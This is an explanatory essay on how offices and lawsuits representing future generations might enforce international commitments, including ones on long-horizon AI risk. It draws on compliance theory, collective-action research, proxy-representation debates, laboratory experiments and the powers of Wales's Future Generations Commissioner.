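# Institutions that represent future generations as enforcers of international commitments, and what they could do about long-horizon AI risks

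## What is a compliance constituency, and why do distant risks lack one?

Institutions for future generations are public offices that speak for people not yet born. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, and Hungary set up an ombudsman with a similar role. Young people in several countries have filed lawsuits with a related aim, mostly over climate change. These offices and lawsuits matter to international agreements because governments often promise one another to prevent harm that would come much later, as they have with climate change. Governments may come to make similar promises about long-horizon AI risk, meaning severe harm that AI might cause years or decades from now, largely to people who cannot yet show an injury.

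Whether an office or a lawsuit of this kind could hold a government to its commitments depends on why governments comply with international agreements at all. They typically do, which is something of a puzzle because, as Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024) observe, international organisations seldom have the power to force a state to comply. In theory, other states could punish violations. Since the mid-1980s the standard model in the field has been the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which every player is tempted to cheat but cooperates because the others can retaliate in the next round. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai thinks this model fits practice poorly. In *Compliance mechanisms* (2007), Dai writes that even when an international body supplies information about who is complying, other states are often not the ones that use it to reward or punish.

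Governments comply with agreements partly because they rarely join ones that require things they don't intend to do, a point made in a 2013 post on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog. A good record of compliance may therefore show only that the signatories chose promises that were easy to keep. But this selection can't explain why countries that signed the same agreement comply to different degrees. Dai looks to domestic politics for an explanation. When a government breaks an agreement, some people at home gain and others lose, and the losers may pressure the government.

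Dai formalized this idea in *Why Comply?* (2005) with a game-theoretic model, illustrated by the European agreements on acid rain. In the model, a government's decision to comply depends on the electoral leverage and information of the domestic groups with a stake in it. Electoral leverage is roughly how much a group can help or hurt the government at the polls, and information is how much it knows about what the government is doing. A group needs both, because a government has little to fear from voters who do not know about a breach or from well-informed experts with no votes behind them. Weak international bodies can therefore be useful by telling the relevant domestic groups what their government is doing. Dai (2007) develops this at book length, arguing that institutions that cannot reward or punish governments may still have powerful effects by strengthening domestic groups.

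A compliance constituency is a group of people inside a country who want an international commitment kept and can put pressure on their government to keep it. Exporters who would lose a foreign market if the commitment were broken are one example. In the model, elections do not necessarily favor compliance. If compliance hurts the group with the votes, a government that fears the voters will break the agreement.

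### Who notices a breach

Three years earlier, Dai had examined where such information comes from. That work started from McCubbins and Schwartz's (1984) study of the US Congress, *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, whose subtitle contrasts "police patrols" with "fire alarms". Congress cannot watch every federal agency. In a patrol, legislators inspect agencies directly, which takes a lot of effort. A fire alarm takes much less, because Congress makes it easy for citizens and interest groups to watch the agencies that affect them and to complain when something goes wrong. Groups watch more closely when a decision hurts them more. Legislators still have to respond to the complaints, and Hall and Miler (2008) remark that political scientists know far less about when individual legislators choose to step in than about the procedures that invite complaints.

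Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, applied the fire-alarm model of oversight to treaties, with the caveat that an international body has less leverage over its member states than Congress has over an agency. When a government breaks an agreement, the natural candidates to sound the alarm are the victims of the breach. Whether they can do so depends on three things.

The first question is whether the effect of the breach is apparent or latent. A firm shut out of a foreign market notices at once, but nobody feels the ozone layer thinning. The second is whether the source is obvious or ambiguous. Fishermen can see that the catch has fallen without knowing which country's fleet took too much. Dai calls victims low-cost monitors only if they can tell both that they have been hurt and who hurt them. The third is whether the victims' own state wants to protect them. It does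 when the state itself is the victim, as in arms control, but not when the state is doing the harm, as in most human rights abuse. When a foreign government harms private people or firms, the answer depends on whether protecting them conflicts with a stronger domestic interest.

Dai collapses the first two into one (can victims detect a breach cheaply?), crosses it with the third, and gets four arrangements.

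| | Victims can detect a breach cheaply | Victims cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Their state protects them** | Victims detect, states complain: the world trade rules | A treaty organisation inspects: the International Monetary Fund, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| **Their state does not, or only partly** | Victims detect, NGOs publicise: human rights | NGOs do most of both: the environment |

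At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the potential victims are creditor governments, which could lose money if a borrower does not make the budget cuts and other changes it agreed to. They cannot see from abroad how much credit the borrower's banks are extending. The country's banks and state-owned firms might see it, but austerity hurts them too, and they have no reason to report it. So the creditors pay for a strong central monitor, whose staff visit the borrower's capital, study the accounts and report to the IMF's executive directors. Nuclear weapons pose a similar problem, because nobody feels the effects of a secret programme until somebody tests a bomb. South Africa essentially hid twenty years of nuclear activity from the public. States therefore let the International Atomic Energy Agency carry out routine inspections, every six months according to Dai, and special inspections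 when it suspects something.

Trade works differently because firms lose sales when a state breaches its commitments. Only states can file complaints under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization, but the information usually starts with an affected company that goes to its government. The trade system has a central review mechanism, but Dai finds that it uncovers very little. Breaches come to light mainly through firms' complaints, though most of these never become formal cases, because the firm has to think the loss worth documenting and the government has to think the case worth bringing.

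Victims of human rights abuses know what happened to them and who did it, but the culprit is their own government. States agreed to report on themselves under the major human rights conventions, yet by 1992 nearly all of the 164 parties were late with at least one report, according to a UN survey that Dai cites. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) supplied information that governments did not. Two Nigerian lawyers founded one such NGO in 1987. Its staff and volunteers visited 65 prisons, and the resulting report drew in the press and then international human rights groups.

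Environmental agreements do badly on both dimensions. Effects are often latent or hard to trace, and states have mixed interests, since each wants its neighbours to stop polluting but would rather not burden its own industry. A US government audit of seven environmental treaties found that only 13 of 57 parties filed any report in 1990. Here too, NGOs, some of them large, did part of the monitoring. Greenpeace caught Russia dumping nuclear waste in the Sea of Japan and gave the whaling commission evidence against Chile and Spain. Dai still judges this to be perhaps the least systematic of the four arrangements. NGOs choose their targets, and they often care more about the political effect of a finding than about a full account of who is complying.

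A breach whose harm lies decades away belongs in the environmental corner, and further into it than the ozone layer. The potential victims of ozone loss were at least alive, and scientists could warn them. As for protection by the state, Dai suggests measuring it, for private victims abroad, by how well they have organised politically. People who do not exist have not organised at all. (Some AI harms, such as an injury that a faulty system causes today, would sit elsewhere in the table.)

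### Who finds it worth acting

People may notice a breach and still not act on it. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily band together to pursue it, even if they are all rational, agree on the goal and would all gain. A successful campaign benefits everyone in the group, including those who did not contribute. In a large group, one person's contribution makes almost no difference to the result, so each person does better by leaving the work to others, and the work does not get done. The exceptions are groups that can coerce their members or reward them separately for joining in, and small groups, where one member may have enough at stake to act anyway. Even small groups tend to do less than would be best for them, with their largest members doing a disproportionate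 share of the work. Ostrom records that the argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

An example with invented numbers shows how much the distribution of a loss matters. A government has signed a treaty that limits a pollutant but quietly lets ten chemical firms exceed the limit. The breach saves each firm £3 million and causes £60 million of damage in total. Documenting the breach and campaigning against it would cost £1 million and have an even chance of making the government comply in time to prevent the damage.

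Suppose first that the damage falls on 20 fisheries, £3 million each. A fishery that paid for the whole £1 million campaign would get an even chance of saving £3 million, which is worth £1.5 million to it. It would prefer that another fishery paid, but if none does, it still gains on average by acting alone. These fisheries are concentrated victims, meaning identifiable people or firms who each lose enough from a breach to notice it and act.

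If the same £60 million is spread over six million residents, at £10 each, the campaign is worth £30 million to them together, thirty times what it costs. But it is worth only £5 to each resident, so none of them would pay £1 million for it, and few would write a letter.

In a final case, the damage is eighty years ahead and far worse, say £10,000 for each of six million people not yet born, or £60 billion. Nobody who will bear the loss is alive to weigh it against the price of a campaign, and that would still be true if the damage were a hundred times greater.

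Real groups do better than Olson's logic predicts, and Dai lists some reasons. A few firms may be enough to get a government's attention, without the rest of their industry. Victims who can win redress for themselves have a private reason to complain. NGOs depend largely on membership fees, and exposing a violation brings in members. Only the last of these reasons helps future people, and only partly, because distant harms are harder to publicize. Greenpeace could spread a picture of a Soviet whaler firing a harpoon over one of its inflatable boats, but an NGO would have little to photograph when a safety standard is weakened and the effects may appear in forty years.

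Olson wrote that his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic and religious organisations, which are the bodies most likely to take up the cause of strangers. He also thought that groups of altruists acting together were too rare to matter in practice. The existence of large environmental organisations suggests that he was too pessimistic, but it does not show that such groups form wherever they are needed.

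Another way around Olson's problem would be for ordinary voters to dislike broken promises as such. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the political penalty a leader faces for going back on a public commitment. This penalty can arise without any victims if the public cares about consistency. Survey experiments in the United States provide some support for this idea. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, found that criticism by foreign countries moved American opinion towards honouring the Paris Agreement on climate change. In related experiments, Tingley (2019), in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, reports much higher support for emissions policies in scenarios where the US had joined Paris, although the agreement's targets are voluntary. These results are encouraging for agreements about distant harm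 because neither depends on anyone having suffered yet.

Answering a survey takes little effort, however, and other evidence points the other way. Stephen Chaudoin's *Promises or policies?* reports a randomised experiment on trade agreements that tested whether people care more about a leader keeping a promise or about the policy itself. People who already held firm views on trade, for or against, reacted little to news of a broken agreement. This suggests that the people most likely to punish a breach simply because it is a breach are those with no strong opinion on the subject, who are not usually the ones who organise.

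### The losers mobilise too

So far this section has assumed that the groups that profit from a breach do nothing. In the example above, the ten chemical firms would each lose £3 million if the government complied, the same amount each fishery would gain, and there are fewer firms than fisheries. By Olson's reasoning, the firms should organise at least as easily.

Chaudoin made the main objection to this approach in a working paper that Duck of Minerva summarised. In his model, an international institution decides whether to announce that a government is not complying. Two domestic groups, one for compliance and one against, then choose simultaneously how hard to fight, and the chance that the government complies depends on the first group's effort relative to the second's. Dai's framework also includes groups that lose from compliance, but Chaudoin adds that they respond to the announcement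 too.

His main result is that outside pressure helps most when the two sides are about equally strong. A calculation cruder than his model shows why. Suppose the chance of compliance equals the fisheries' share of everything the two sides spend. If each side spends £1 million, the chance is 50 per cent. If a treaty body then announces the breach and the fisheries double their spending, the chance rises to 67 per cent. Had the fisheries started with £100,000 against the firms' £1 million, doubling would have raised it only from 9 to 17 per cent. Had they started with £10 million, it would have risen only from 91 to 95 per cent. But if the firms in the evenly matched contest also double their spending, the chance returns to 50 per cent, and the only effect of the announcement is that both sides spend more.

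Chaudoin uses Kenya as an illustration. Before the 2013 election, the International Criminal Court (ICC) had indicted two leading politicians, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, for their roles on opposite sides of the violence after the 2007 vote. The indictments gave the two men a common enemy. They joined forces, and Kenyatta won the presidency. The indictments did reduce his support, apparently by a good deal, in regions where it had been moderate. They made little difference where he had been very strong or very weak, as the model would predict. The pattern may extend beyond Kenya. Hillebrecht (2020), in *International Criminal Accountability and the Domestic Politics of Resistance*, finds that five of the 32 people the ICC had indicted then ran for high office, and all five won. The sample is small, and politicians who expect to lose tend not to run, so the count is better evidence that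 a backlash can happen than of how often it does.

A reader of the blog offered a decent defense of the model against this objection. Before a country joins an agreement, the groups that favour the status quo have usually mobilised already, which is why they have been getting their way, while the groups that would gain from cooperation have barely begun. An institution that mobilises both sides therefore helps the second more, because it has more room to grow. The post's author replied that nobody fights at full strength for a status quo that no one is challenging, so its defenders probably have room to grow too. Neither offered data. The defense seems stronger for trade, where exporters already exist and could organise if given a reason, than for distant harm, where there may be nobody to mobilise.

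The objection does mean that finding a group that wants a commitment kept is not enough, and that its strength should be compared with that of the group on the other side. People who are not yet born spend nothing, so in the arithmetic above, any spending by the other side outweighs theirs. The firms that profit from the breach may not even need to lobby. If they don't, the commitment will look undisputed from outside, and observers could easily mistake the lack of dispute for compliance.

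### Four tasks

Dai separates detecting a breach from bringing it to light, because a prisoner may know perfectly well that the guards are torturing people and have no safe way to say so. Dai also treats being able to collect information and being able to use it to change behaviour as different matters; in the 2005 model, the second comes from votes. And in the human rights cases, a victim who speaks out may attract more abuse, while Chaudoin's losers will fight whoever raised the alarm. Anyone who is to police a government's promise therefore has four tasks:

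1. detect a breach;
2. make it public;
3. impose a cost on those responsible;
4. survive their displeasure.

An exporter can do all four. It sees its foreign orders fall, takes the evidence to its own trade ministry, gets a formal complaint filed that may go against the other country, and can keep selling elsewhere even if the foreign government resents it. A dissident can see a violation and sometimes take the evidence to someone who can act on it, but can't bring about consequences for the government and may go to prison for trying.

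Future generations, meaning people not yet born, can do none of these tasks. They cannot detect a breach that happens before they exist, and by the time its effects are plain, its source may be untraceable. They cannot publish anything, vote, take their business elsewhere or instruct a lawyer. By the time they are born, the ministers who broke the promise will be retired or dead, and beyond any penalty. As for the fourth task, no government can jail or bankrupt the unborn, but it can punish whoever speaks for them. Courts treat living children and young people differently, because they exist and some can already point to an injury.

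Everything on the list therefore falls to a proxy, a person, office or litigant who acts for people who cannot act for themselves. An NGO can be a proxy, as can a statutory commissioner with a budget. A proxy can be given powers that no scattered group of victims would have, such as a right to see government papers. But it does not feel the harm, so it has to search for breaches that the people who run a fishery would have noticed, and it needs some other reason to act. It also needs money, and a public office gets its money from the same state whose promises it is supposed to police.

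## Can anyone speak for people who do not exist yet, and does it change decisions?

If people not yet born need a proxy, someone has to decide who it should be, what it may do and what gives it the right to act. Political theorists have worked on these questions since at least the 1990s. *Institutions for Future Generations* (2016), an essay collection edited by the philosophers Iñigo González-Ricoy and Axel Gosseries, brings together many of their answers.

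Most of this work starts from the complaint that democracies favor people alive now. In *Representing Future Generations*, Thompson (2010) calls this bias in the laws "presentism" and gives four reasons for it. People prefer benefits that come soon. Representatives listen to the people a law affects, but only the living can speak to them. Politicians hold office for a few years and want results before they leave. Finally, older people have a lot of votes. In the United States, for example, Social Security taxes younger people to pay for benefits larger than they can expect to receive themselves.

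Thompson also sees some good in presentism, because a government that answers to living voters is less likely to sacrifice them for a utopia. Other systems do not seem to do better. In *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, González-Ricoy points out that democracies look after forests, public finances and early childhood education better than autocracies do.

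### Seats, delays and trustees

In 1996 the political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed reserving some seats in parliament for representatives of future generations, who would have the same powers as other members. Only environmentalists and their organisations, which Dobson calls the "environmental sustainability lobby", could vote for these members or stand for the seats. According to *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations* (Ekeli 2016), the idea is that environmentalists care about posterity and know something about the risks to it, so they would vote out a member who neglected it.

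Ekeli objects that environmentalists would get two votes and everyone else one, though Dobson suggests that environmentalists could give up their ordinary vote. Ekeli also argues that future people have an interest in budget deficits and pension plans as well as the environment, and that it isn't obvious that environmentalists know best what is good for posterity. Ekeli's last objection is that a small bloc can't stop much. In a parliament of 300, reserving 5 per cent of the seats would give posterity 15 votes. The bloc's members could introduce bills, make speeches and trade votes, but a determined majority could ignore them.

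Ekeli would let any third of an ordinary parliament, with no reserved seats, delay a bill until after the next election or force a referendum on it one to two years later. The minority would first have to make a plausible case that the bill could seriously harm future generations. The minority's opponents would then have to rebut that case, and could ask a constitutional court to throw out the demand if the case was weak or the motive tactical. Ekeli hopes the threat of delay alone would make majorities listen, since they dislike waiting. He admits his rule would be useless if short-sighted parties held more than two thirds of the seats.

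Ekeli's minority could impose consequences on a government, which Dobson's members mostly could not. But its powers apply to bills, and a government can break an international commitment without passing one. In the earlier example, the government let the ten chemical firms exceed the limit, so a parliamentary minority would have had no bill to delay.

Thompson thinks it is a mistake to put representatives of posterity in parliament. He was writing about Dobson's plan and an earlier one by Ekeli, in which every citizen would cast a second vote for posterity's members. He argues that nobody can say how many seats future generations deserve, and that attempts to make their representatives resemble ordinary ones compromise some other democratic principle, such as equal votes. He prefers trustees who stand outside ordinary politics, modeled on the tribunes of the plebs in the Roman Republic, who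 could veto legislation and force consideration of their own proposals. A modern version might be a commission of experts or an assembly of randomly chosen citizens.

Thompson's trustees could suspend an action by the legislature or the executive until a court reviewed it. They could also make a government publish a "posterity impact statement" justifying the harm its plans might do, and make it pay into a trust fund when it failed. Thompson offers these powers as speculation, but they are better suited to enforcing commitments than Ekeli's because they apply to the executive.

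However, the trustees would protect only future people's ability to govern themselves, not the rest of their welfare. Thompson adapts John Locke's rule about taking land from the commons to argue that each generation should leave its successors "enough and as good" democratic control as it has. This standard would cover a government that rigged the constitution in its own favour, but it would leave out much of what a climate treaty is for, unless climate damage became bad enough to threaten democratic government.

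### Nobody in the future can dismiss the proxy

A representative ordinarily acts for people who chose them or can remove them. This is why we can say that the American people acted when Congress passed a law, as Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey (2019) put it in *Enfranchising the future*, a review of the field. Future people can't choose or remove a representative. The philosopher Anja Karnein worries that someone who claims to speak for future people may use them to push a personal agenda, knowing that they can't contradict it.

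Several theorists reply that representation doesn't always need an election. Andrew Rehfeld argues that it depends on whether the relevant audience accepts someone as a representative. If a court accepts that a litigant speaks for future generations, the litigant does so for the court's purposes. This explains where a proxy gets its power, but a court could accept the wrong person, and Rehfeld's critics argue that the audience needs some standard for choosing.

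Jane Mansbridge's work suggests one way to represent people who do not exist yet. A gay legislator may represent gay people in districts that never voted for him, because he shares their interests or stands for policies they would want. By the same reasoning, environmentalists or the young might represent the unborn. But the young may prefer adaptation spending, which protects them within their own lifetimes, to emissions cuts that mostly help people later, and studies disagree on whether they discount the future less than the old do. Byskov and Hyams (2022), in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, ask whom future people would accept as representatives if they could be consulted. They choose communities that climate change is already hurting, because these communities have a motive to act and their experience is closest to what later generations will go through.

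Another model is the jury, which nobody elects but which should act roughly as the community would if the community heard the evidence. Philip Pettit calls this "indicative" representation, and it requires a clear brief, independence and some competence. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey think offices for future generations fit this description fairly well. The offices are weakest on independence, since politicians appoint and fund them, and have closed or merged some.

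These theories show how someone could count as a representative without winning an election. They do less to address Karnein's worry, because a proxy who meets every condition on the first day can later stop meeting them. The check has to come from living people, and Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey name parliament, auditors, interest groups and the press. These groups will probably notice a proxy who is corrupt or who interferes too much. They are less likely to complain about one who is too gentle with the government, and ministers certainly won't complain about that.

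### Nobody knows who they will be or what they will want

We can't be sure that people in 2150 will want national parks or need renewable fuels, and they will disagree with one another. It is also unclear who counts as part of a future generation. *Defining Future Generations*, which draws on a survey of 65 futures scholars and foresight experts, finds policy documents surprisingly vague about this, and Israel's commissioner had to consider whether living children counted.

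Thompson accepts that this uncertainty rules out a detailed programme on behalf of future people. But he thinks we can reasonably assume that nobody will want toxic chemicals, foul air or chronic disease. Not knowing what future people will choose is also a reason to protect their ability to choose, which is partly why he gives his trustees a limited job.

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised another difficulty, known as the non-identity problem. Suppose a government uses up its cheap fuel instead of conserving it. Over a century, that choice affects where people live and work, whom they meet and when they have children, until everyone alive is someone who would not have existed under the other policy. A woman born in 2150 into the depleted country can't say that the policy made her worse off, because without it she would never have been born. This threatens the idea of a proxy for future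 generations, because the people the proxy represents seem to have no complaint about the policy.

According to the Blog of the APA, most philosophers probably believe the problem has a solution. One solution is to give rights to future people as a type, whoever they turn out to be, much as a building code protects whoever ends up living in the house. The fact that they don't exist yet is less of an obstacle, because they will have rights once they are born, and living people can already do things that will violate those rights. Thompson's trustees avoid the problem differently. They protect a democratic process, so they don't need to identify a particular person whom a policy harms.

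A proxy that polices international commitments only needs to check whether the government is doing what it has already promised in writing to do for future generations. It doesn't have to work out what people in 2150 would like, an advantage that theorists don't discuss much. But when a promise is vague, for instance when a government has agreed to take "adequate precautions" without saying against what, the proxy has to guess what those people would want.

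### Power for the future comes out of somebody's hands today

Dobson's plan would give environmentalists extra votes, and Ekeli's would let a third of parliament delay a decision until after an election or referendum. Ekeli defends his plan by arguing that the minority can only affect the procedure, because a majority still decides in the end. He also argues that a majority has a weaker claim to obedience if it ignores people its decision will seriously affect, so pausing to consider them makes the result more democratic.

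Beckman (2023), in *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power*, disputes the premise that legitimacy always requires democracies to include future generations. In earlier work that Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey discuss, he argues that present laws affect future people but do not bind them, because only future people can enforce laws in the future, so they are free to repeal the laws they inherit. That seems right about laws, but it helps little with their effects, since a parliament in 2150 could repeal every climate policy of the 2020s and still be unable to restore the ice that had melted.

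Beckman's argument affects what a proxy has to prove. If democracy itself required someone to speak for the unborn, the office would be worth having even if nobody listened. But proxies justified by preventing injustice have to prevent some, and another institution might do it better. Living voters also lose less control when the proxy enforces a commitment their own parliament approved than when it makes policy. They still lose some, since they may change their minds about a treaty and want to leave it.

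In the *Conclusion* of their book on representing future generations in climate policy, Lawrence and Reder (2025) defend proxy representation and call for collective experimentation with it. Researchers have run small experiments, with students and strangers playing for money.

### A spokesperson in the room

In 2014 Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues at Kochi University of Technology in Japan tested whether one person who speaks for the future can change what a group decides (*Negotiating with the future*, 2016). They put students into groups of three and arranged the groups in chains, with each group standing for a generation. Five groups in each chain made decisions, and a sixth only received what the fifth left it. Each deciding group had ten minutes to choose between two options and agree on how to share the money.

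In the first group of a chain, Option A paid 3,600 yen and Option B paid 2,700. Choosing A cut both amounts by 900 yen for the next group, while choosing B left them as they were. If all five groups chose B, each got 2,700 yen, or 13,500 in total. If all five chose A, they got 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and nothing, or 9,000 in total. Every group earned more by choosing A, and later groups had no way to reward or punish it.

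In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group drew a card with instructions to negotiate on behalf of later groups. The instructions didn't mention generations or sustainability. The spokesperson's own pay still depended on what the group chose and how it shared the money.

| | No spokesperson | With a spokesperson |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose B | 7 of 25 (28%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
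| Ordinary members who favoured B by the end | 21 of 75 (28%) | 36 of 67 (54%) |
| Groups choosing B where all three members were "prosocial" | 7 of 16 | 8 of 14 |
| Groups choosing B where at least one was not | 0 of 9 | 13 of 21 |

The gap between 28 and 60 per cent is large, and a chi-squared test put the probability of a gap at least this big arising by chance at about 2 per cent. The test assumes that the 60 decisions were independent, but they weren't quite, because each group could see its predecessors' choices on a whiteboard. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for a group's place in the chain and the money available to it.

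The second row of the table is the most encouraging for defenders of proxies. About half of the spokespersons' fellow group members came round to B. If the spokesperson had only added a vote for B, the other two members would have chosen it about as often as students in the control groups did. The groups with a spokesperson also talked for longer, nearly six minutes on average compared with three and a half.

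People count as "prosocial" on a standard questionnaire if they tend to choose outcomes that are good for everyone and roughly equal. Having a spokesperson made little difference to groups made up entirely of prosocial people, but a large difference to other groups. These comparisons rest on small numbers, and the students filled in the questionnaire after the discussion, which may have affected their answers.

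However, ten of the 33 spokespeople whose final opinion the researchers could classify ended up favouring A, the option that took money from the people they were speaking for. They shared in the proceeds, and this is a mild version of what Karnein fears. All five groups chose B in only one of the seven chains with spokespeople. A 60 per cent success rate is good for one decision, but a commitment that has to last for several governments needs a higher one.

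Kamijo and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. The Japanese students may have taken the role seriously because a professor was running the session. Participants could also see the next groups in the waiting room, which made future generations much more vivid than they usually are. Each group had only three members, so its one spokesperson had a large share of the conversation.

Later work has mostly varied the method rather than repeated it. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) had participants make decisions alone instead of in groups. In each of 36 situations, participants chose between a larger payment that imposed an irreversible cost on those who followed and a smaller one that didn't. They made the sustainable choice more often when they took the perspective of future generations.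 This suggests that part of the effect comes from imagining the future, and that a spokesperson may be only one way to prompt it. Saijo co-wrote both papers, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

Saijo's research programme, Future Design, has also worked with local districts in Japan. Some residents play an imaginary future generation, others speak for the present, and the two groups discuss a vision for the district. In one municipality, the plan they agreed on included more than half of the measures that the future groups had first proposed. These discussions involve ordinary residents and are closer to politics than a game played for small sums of money. But counting the measures doesn't show how expensive they were, and agreeing on a vision is easier than voting for the taxes to pay for it.

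### Binding the people who would take too much

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) found a bigger effect without anyone speaking for future generations. Groups of five shared a pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow.

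When people decided individually, about 68 per cent took their fair share of 10 units or fewer, but the pools still collapsed. The researchers started 20 pools, and 18 of the games went on to a second generation, but only four of those pools had refilled. By the fourth generation, none were left.

In another 20 games, each member voted on how much everyone should take, and all five then took the median amount. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended.

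Voting protects the pool mostly because the median vote overrides the minority who want to take more. Suppose that three people want to take 10 units each and two want to take 20. Without a vote, they take 70 and empty the pool. With a vote, the median is 10, so they take 50 and the pool refills. A group without a vote needs almost everyone to cooperate, while a group that votes needs only three of its five members. If each person has a 68 per cent chance of cooperating, all five will cooperate only about 15 per cent of the time, but at least three will do so about 81 per cent of the time. Voting also raised the share of cooperators to 88 per cent, and at that level a group has a majority of cooperators nearly 99 per cent of the time. Hauser and colleagues think that some people had wanted to leave enough for the next group but saw no point in it if others were going to empty the pool.

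Voting still worked fairly well when the researchers reduced the share of the pool that a group could safely take, although each cut of ten percentage points lowered a pool's chance of survival by about 15 points. Voting failed when it did not bind everyone. In another treatment, three of the five members were bound by the median of their own votes, while the other two took what they liked. Simulations based on the participants' choices suggest that only 1.5 per cent of pools would survive 15 generations under this rule, compared with 84 per cent under full voting. Hauser and colleagues compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which bound only some countries.

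The games support a different remedy for presentism from the one Dobson or Thompson had in mind. If most living people are already willing to leave something behind, future generations may gain more from a rule that restrains the minority than from an eloquent advocate. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics about the research leaves open whether voting made people feel more responsible or just gave confidence to those who already did. Kamijo and colleagues object that voting relies on the altruism of the living, and their own control groups did not show enough of it. The two approaches could be combined, with a binding rule to restrain the minority and a proxy to watch for anyone who gets around it.

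The 68 per cent figure is also slight evidence that the public might support institutions of this kind, though leaving a few units in a pool is very different from wanting to fund a commissioner.

### What a cabinet has that a laboratory lacks

A country that appoints a commissioner for the future probably cares more about the future to begin with, so it is hard to tell what difference the commissioner made. In the Kochi experiment, students were assigned at random by drawing cards, so the difference between groups with and without a spokesperson is decent evidence that a spokesperson can change minds.

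Choosing B cost a group only 900 yen, though, or about three dollars per member. A government that keeps a commitment on emissions may have to close power stations and lose seats in the towns around them. The next group was also at most an hour away, and Kamijo and colleagues acknowledge that real delays could change how people decide.

Self-interest may also matter more than these games allow for. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave some players a 50 per cent chance of passing the resource on to themselves in the next generation, a stake that people who expect to be dead when the harm arrives do not have. These players cooperated more than players without that chance, except when the researchers also played them a recording of people chatting, which may have made the group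 seem larger.

The spokespeople in Kochi also had an easy version of the four tasks. They had nothing to detect, because everyone in the room had seen the full table of payments, and the discussion made the choice plain to everyone. No industry paid the other two students to choose A, and nobody could remove the spokesperson or cut their budget for the next round. A harder test would let the other members vote the spokesperson out before choosing.

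## What can Wales's Future Generations Commissioner do, and what has it changed?

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, an official spokesperson for people not yet born, since 2016. The Welsh Parliament (Senedd) created the post through the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, which followed a national consultation called "The Wales We Want". Sophie Howe was the first commissioner, and Derek Walker took over in 2023. They have had to persuade dozens of public organisations with tight budgets, and they depend on ministers to fund their office.

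### What the Act requires of public bodies

The Act covers 55 organisations, including the Welsh Government, councils, health boards, fire authorities and national parks (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026*, 2026). Each must follow the "sustainable development principle", which means meeting people's needs today without compromising those of future generations. To do this, each organisation sets itself well-being objectives, takes steps to achieve them and reports on its progress.

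The objectives must serve seven national goals: a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities, and with a vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language. The Act also sets out five ways of working. A public body must balance short-term and long-term needs, try to prevent problems, consider how its objectives affect the goals and other bodies' work (integration), collaborate with others, and involve people with an interest in the outcome. For example, a health board choosing a hospital site should consider how patients will reach it in thirty years, and should consult both the patients and the council that plans local buses.

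Public bodies write their own objectives, so a council under investigation has written much of the standard it has to meet. A firm complaining about a trade barrier is in a stronger position because it can point to terms its government agreed with other governments.

International agreements affect the Commissioner's work only indirectly, because the UK government signs treaties on behalf of Wales and the Act does not cover UK ministers. A Welsh body could put a climate target from an international agreement into its objectives, or argue that a globally responsible Wales ought to meet it. But the Commissioner has no specific power to check compliance with treaties. Wales is therefore a test of whether a proxy can hold public bodies to long-term duties in domestic law, which is probably easier than holding a national government to an international commitment.

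Under section 18, the Commissioner promotes the sustainable development principle and encourages public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. Section 19 lets the Commissioner advise any public body, including on climate change, and anyone else who wants to contribute to the goals. The Commissioner may also encourage good practice and cooperation between bodies, and research the goals and the national indicators, the statistics that ministers use to measure progress. Section 21 lets the Commissioner recommend changes to the goals or indicators. These sections cover advice and research, while the power to investigate a particular body is in section 20.

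### A section 20 review, step by step

A section 20 review is a formal investigation into whether a public body is protecting future generations' ability to meet their needs. The Commissioner can examine what the body is doing to meet its objectives, how far it is meeting them, and whether it followed the sustainable development principle when it set them. One review can cover several bodies.

The latest review, Project Ynni (*ynni* is Welsh for energy), looks at how ministers and public bodies plan for renewable power. Business News Wales reported in *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* that Walker would spend July and August 2026 gathering views from community groups, businesses, experts and public bodies, and announce the exact focus in October. He launched the review in November, according to Price's *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*.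 The Act does not require this early consultation. Howe started her review of the Welsh Government with terms of reference on 31 January 2022, and her office then did a literature review and other research, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales's *Section 20 review 2022*.

During a review, the Commissioner can require a body to hand over relevant information unless another law forbids it, whereas an NGO would have to rely on freedom of information requests, leaks or goodwill. The Commissioner must also consider any examination of the same body by the Auditor General for Wales, who audits public spending and separately checks whether bodies apply the principle. After the review, the Commissioner must publish a report with any recommendations and send ministers a copy, so the matter can't be settled privately.

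The public body then has to respond, though there is some disagreement about how much this obliges it to do. Under section 22 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, headed "Duty to follow recommendations", the body "must take all reasonable steps to follow" what the Commissioner recommends after a section 20 review, unless it "is satisfied that there is good reason for it not to" or "decides on an alternative course of action". It must publish its response, and if it doesn't follow the recommendation, it must explain why and describe any alternative.

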